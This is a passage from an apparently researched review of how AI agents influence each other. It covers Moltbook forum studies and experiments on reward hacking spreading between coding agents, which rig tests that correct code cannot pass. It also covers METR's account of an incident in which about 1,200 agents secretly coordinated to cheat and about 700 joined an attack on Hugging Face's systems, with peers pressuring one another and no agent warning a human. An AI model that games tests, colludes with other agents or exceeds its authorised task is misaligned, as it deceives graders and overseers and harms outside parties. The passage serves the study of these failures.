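An agent that learned from votes would have positive progress. Typical progress was zero, and it looked the same after the researchers shuffled the votes. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect, since an agent's 20 posts after commenting were no closer to that post than its 20 posts before.

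No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents that attracted the most attention changed from day to day. In 45 posts, Li, Li and Zhou also asked for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Fifteen of these posts received comments, but only one received valid recommendations, and those didn't agree with each other.

Feng and colleagues used a full month of data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents respond strongly to rewards. Their evidence is that popular agents wrote up to about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. But the share fell to about 35% among less popular agents, so many of them posted less after their most upvoted post than before it. Agents' posts also matched their declared personalities less after that post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. Similarity was already declining over time, however, and this analysis has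 no control like the shuffled votes. The test by Li, Li and Zhou is therefore stronger evidence on feedback, although it covers less than two weeks and only agents that post heavily.

The evidence for shared norms is somewhat better. Of 189 larger submolts, 130 had at least one recognisable type of recurring post. Some of this is unsurprising, since a community for introductions will naturally attract them. The agents' response to spam is more interesting. On 9 February, automated commands for creating a crypto token made up 96% of all posts on the site. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts elsewhere that discussed the spam, and 305 of them complained about it, some in communities it hadn't reached. The agents evidently shared an expectation about what a forum is for. They may have had this expectation before they joined, though, because most language models would probably object to such spam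 when asked alone.

Agents did seem to affect each other within a single thread. When a post was hostile to another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. A contentious subject could explain part of the difference. If the influence is real, it is compatible with the results of Li, Li and Zhou, who tested for changes in what an agent posted later.

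### How many of the posts came from people

Agents may also have responded weakly to votes because many accounts were doing what their owners told them. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

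Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify the steered accounts by their timing. An agent that acts only when OpenClaw wakes it should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it whenever they like will disturb the rhythm. The measure is

variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

For example, gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 11 hours give 1.54. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, with the rest in between.

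These percentages are less reliable than they look. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only one time in four, at random, would score 0.87 without any human help. One long interruption can also raise the score: an agent with 20 gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours scores about 1.5. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours at the start of February, so agents that were active before and after the shutdown could look steered unless the calculation excludes that gap. The method can also miss human steering, because a person can schedule propaganda at regular intervals.

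Li uses the shutdown as a check. Afterwards, all agents needed their owners' help to log in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. That fits the idea that people were actively running them. But Li also explains the high share of accounts with regular timing over the next few days by saying that these accounts returned before the human operators did, which contradicts the first explanation. Signs of promotion in the posts didn't correlate with timing.

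The evidence about particular episodes is more convincing. Four accounts wrote roughly 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. One theme, the habit of writing about "my human", came from the instructions that Moltbook gave every agent.

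Researchers have mostly dealt with this problem by filtering. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded posts whose comments were mostly duplicates or came from very few accounts. These were only 0.8% of posts but held about half of the stored comments. Li, Li and Zhou removed posts repeated more than 1,000 times. Such filters catch crude spam but miss an agent whose owner has told it to promote a product in varied language. One instruction can determine thousands of posts, even though, as De Marzo, Marin and Garcia argue, there was surely too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. Repeating the feedback test on only the accounts with regular timing would be useful. If votes still had no effect, steering would be a less likely reason.

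### Why influence looks weaker than in experiments

In the two-opinion experiments, groups of agents settled on a meaningless letter, yet on Moltbook hardly anything an agent read seemed to change what it wrote later. Neither setting rewarded agreement, so the lack of a reward can't fully explain the difference. In the experiments, every agent had to choose one of two options while looking at a complete list of the others' choices. A Moltbook agent can write about anything and has no list showing what the majority thinks. Votes show how popular a post is, but not how many agents share its opinion.

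Short memory probably also contributes. An agent reads a few posts, replies and stops running, and those posts may not be in its prompt when it next runs. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports the same preference for recent text among agents that left notes on a public wiki. These agents copied mostly from the page they were reading and only weakly from anything older.

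Fixed instructions are a less convincing explanation, at least in the form of the agents' declared personalities, which hardly predicted what the agents wrote. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings of posts and personalities would exceed. When posts were paired with their own author's personality, only 5.8% exceeded it. Private instructions from owners could still matter, as could the tendencies of the underlying model.

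Time and repeated contact may explain most of the difference between the two networks. If similarity on Chirper.ai rose steadily to six times its starting value in a year, it would have risen by only about 16% in the first 12 days, the length of the period that Li, Li and Zhou studied. Agents on Chirper.ai also choose whom to follow, and about 43% of those connections are mutual. On Moltbook, most agents first met through a feed of new posts, and only about 1% of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions.

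The network studies also measure something different from the experiments. An agent could agree with every post it comments on, then return to its usual subject, and appear uninfluenced in the tests by Li, Li and Zhou. To compare the two settings, a researcher could ask agents a two-option question privately, then post the same question to them in many submolts, showing a running count of answers in half of them.

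## Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents on Moltbook seemed to take little from what they read. Agents that write software together have more reason to learn from each other, because a teammate's code may contain the solution they need. That code may also contain a reward hack, which earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. For example, a program might recognise a test question and print the expected answer without solving the problem.

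Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether such cheating spreads by example. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Vaid could change a single line of what an agent read and keep everything else the same, so the experiments provide better evidence than the town shared by four models, where the case for normative drift rested on one run per town.

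### A test that correct code fails

Vaid used programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails that test.

1. An agent receives a problem and instructions that forbid bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. If it can't complete the task, it should stop and explain why.
2. The agent can open a shared record of the code that its teammates submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, a label says "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.
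3. The agent writes its own code, runs the visible tests and submits.
4. A detector flags suspected cheats. Language models that don't know what the agent saw then check each flag.

Correct code fails the faulty test, so an honest agent can submit it anyway or report the test. Nearly every submission labeled "accepted" is therefore a cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results below are for Luna unless another model is named.

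### One accepted cheat

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 agents, 94% cheated if the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the influence of the example. Live teammates produced these records, and some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make cheating more common both in the records and among the agents who read them. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated.

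Vaid traced this early cheating to one sentence in the teams' instructions, under which a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, with nobody to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when they received this sentence. With an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

A later experiment avoided the problem with live teams by planting cheats in the record. The table shows how many agents cheated after seeing different numbers of planted cheats.

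| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example was enough to produce most of the effect. But Luna cheated 44% of the time without any example, probably because of the sentence about acceptance, so the claim that these agents rarely cheated on their own is only partly true. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

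### Method, permission and pressure

An agent might copy a cheat because it has found a method that works, because the label suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it tends to do what its teammates do. Comparing several of Vaid's conditions helps separate these reasons.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record and nothing about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
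| A teammate's cheat, without labels or the sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The three experiments may not have used exactly the same problems, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, a working method and apparent permission each seem to cause a good deal of cheating. Permission also explains why copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told, in one added line, that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

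There is much less evidence of pressure to fit in. In one experiment, the record showed six teammates, only one of whom had cheated, and 61 of 80 agents cheated too, although following the majority would have meant staying honest. A chat message in which the cheater recommended its approach made almost no difference: 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. A teammate's example therefore adds to the effect, but most of the effect doesn't require another agent.

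Vaid interprets the accepted label as a group norm, much as litter on the ground makes people more willing to litter. The results seem to fit a simpler description, in which agents look for whatever will be accepted and give the rule less weight once nobody appears to enforce it. That description is closer to informational than to normative influence.

The agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning as a reason to copy, though such reasoning can leave out the real causes. Vaid also measured how closely Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity resembled its activity when a prompt permits cheating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this only weakly supports the permission explanation.

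Some agents may also have believed the faulty test was correct. When the record included a note that the test was wrong, GPT-4.1's copying rate fell from 86% to 44% and Terra's from 61% to 32%, but Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%.

### Rejections and warnings

A rejected cheat stays in the record, where other agents can copy it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In a more realistic version, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since the 34% cheating rate is far below the 96% for accepted cheats, though still far above the 6% for an empty record. Vaid suggests deleting rejected cheats from the record but did not test this.

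Warnings worked better. When an honest agent wrote in the team chat that the test was faulty and restated the rule, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 of 84. In the experiment with one cheater among six teammates, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Five teammates who only submitted honest code had not kept the others from cheating, so the explanation seems to have mattered more than the example. Honest examples can even increase cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

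However, a warning has to come early. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their code to.

### New problems and networks of 256

To find out whether cheating becomes a habit, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. But the second problem came in the same conversation, so the first cheat was still in the prompt, often alongside one of the agent's own. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the habit depended mostly on what remained in the prompt.

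Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

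The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating. Only its six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, could see its code, but 11% cheated. The others probably cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail, as in the smaller experiment. The later rise looks like copying, but the results don't show that a single cheater can make a large group cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule even though their networks also had a planted cheater. If the 2% figure includes these agents, it exaggerates the difference between neighbours and non-neighbours on the problem where cheating spread.

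### When a cheat dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied a different kind of cheat and found a different ranking of the models. They trained small models until the models cheated on programming tests, then gave the resulting code to other models as examples. In one series, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in up to 30% of cases. Together with Vaid's results, this suggests that resistance depends on the model version and the type of cheat, so one shouldn't assume that all of a company's models are safe.

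They also derived when a rare cheat spreads. Suppose that each agent reads k programs that passed the test, then writes its own. Let a be the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and s the chance that it solves the task when it sees none. From one agent to the next, the share of cheats among passing programs is multiplied by about

R = k × a / s

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. For example, with k = 5 and a = 10%, R is about 0.6 if agents can solve 80% of the tasks, but 2.5 if they can solve only 20%. R is higher when tasks are hard because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

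The experiments mostly fit this. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. On hard tasks, several models kept cheating after the original cheater had left, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as its code was passed along with increasingly persuasive comments. In Vaid's experiments, s is practically zero because correct code can't pass, so the copying rates there are probably close to a worst case. Teams with solvable tasks may be considerably safer.

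### A hierarchy among 1,200 agents

Impossible tasks also contributed to a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and cooperated to cheat on the test. About 700 of these also joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

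METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves. METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took part in the investigation. Between 8 and 13 July the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The main message board began with a stuck agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

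A hierarchy formed among the agents within a day. The founder gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger computing budget, and this newer agent became the main coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and its recipients often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. Agents called one another "peers" and the group "the collective". They used words such as HOLD, VETO and owner to control shared work, with mixed success. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan, took their silence as consent and went ahead.

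Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the group. One promised to do so, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent had earlier reasoned that "We should obey collective", and it appears to have given in. This resembles normative pressure more closely than anything in Vaid's experiments does. But the agent also believed that its own task was probably lost, so it may have seen little risk in giving in.

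### Joining, refusing and staying silent

When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. That figure covers only agents that had been there at least four hours. Most had presumably spent that time cheating together, and the figure excludes any agents that had already left in disapproval.

Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That sounds like conformity, but most agents also had reasons of their own. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the grading or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

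A few agents refused. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another that ruled out the most disruptive actions but otherwise continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents "walked away" and quotes one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." At least one posted its refusal on the board. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents walked away.

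Open objections could work on smaller matters. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. But a peer's approval could also lead an agent to set aside its doubts. When an agent hesitated because it had no authority to act against an outside company, another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. This was sycophantic in the sense used here, because the agent put another agent's wishes above its assigned task.

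No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. They reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some raised the problem on the board instead. METR notes that they didn't look for a way to reach a human.

Most doubts therefore stayed in the agents' private reasoning, like the private objections in YS's experiment. Vaid's results suggest that posting these doubts early might have helped. But by the time of the attack, the group had been sharing successes for days, and in the experiments a warning had much less effect once a cheat had succeeded.

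### Acting alike without conforming

About 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board also came from the same set of 198, none of which its models had ever solved. Identical agents with the same goal might all do the same thing once they learn it is possible, even if they have no tendency to conform.

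The board itself shows signs of such similarity. Agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, whose founder didn't know about it. Two agents also introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes they invented them separately. A later agent did copy the idea, as it stated in its reasoning.

The agents clearly acted on each other's news. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% of the board after one agent announced a breakthrough. But agents may have joined because the method worked, as in Vaid's experiments, rather than because of pressure from the group. One could test this in a sealed simulation by giving isolated copies of the model the same information, with no sign that other agents were taking part, and counting how many went ahead with the attack.

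Training agents to work in teams may also have contributed. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. METR reports a researcher's suggestion that it might also explain why agents treated peers' requests as instructions, but METR did not investigate this. The agents also lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In later tests on the same benchmark, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore a poor guide to how deployed agents would behave.

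The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that took time to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the analysis agents may have made the group they studied look better coordinated than it was, and can't rule out that the analysis agents were deceptive.

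OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says that any important redactions are marked. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board. The figures on motives and on agents that thought of warning someone depend much more on the AI analysts' judgement, and METR did not have time to check the motives in detail.
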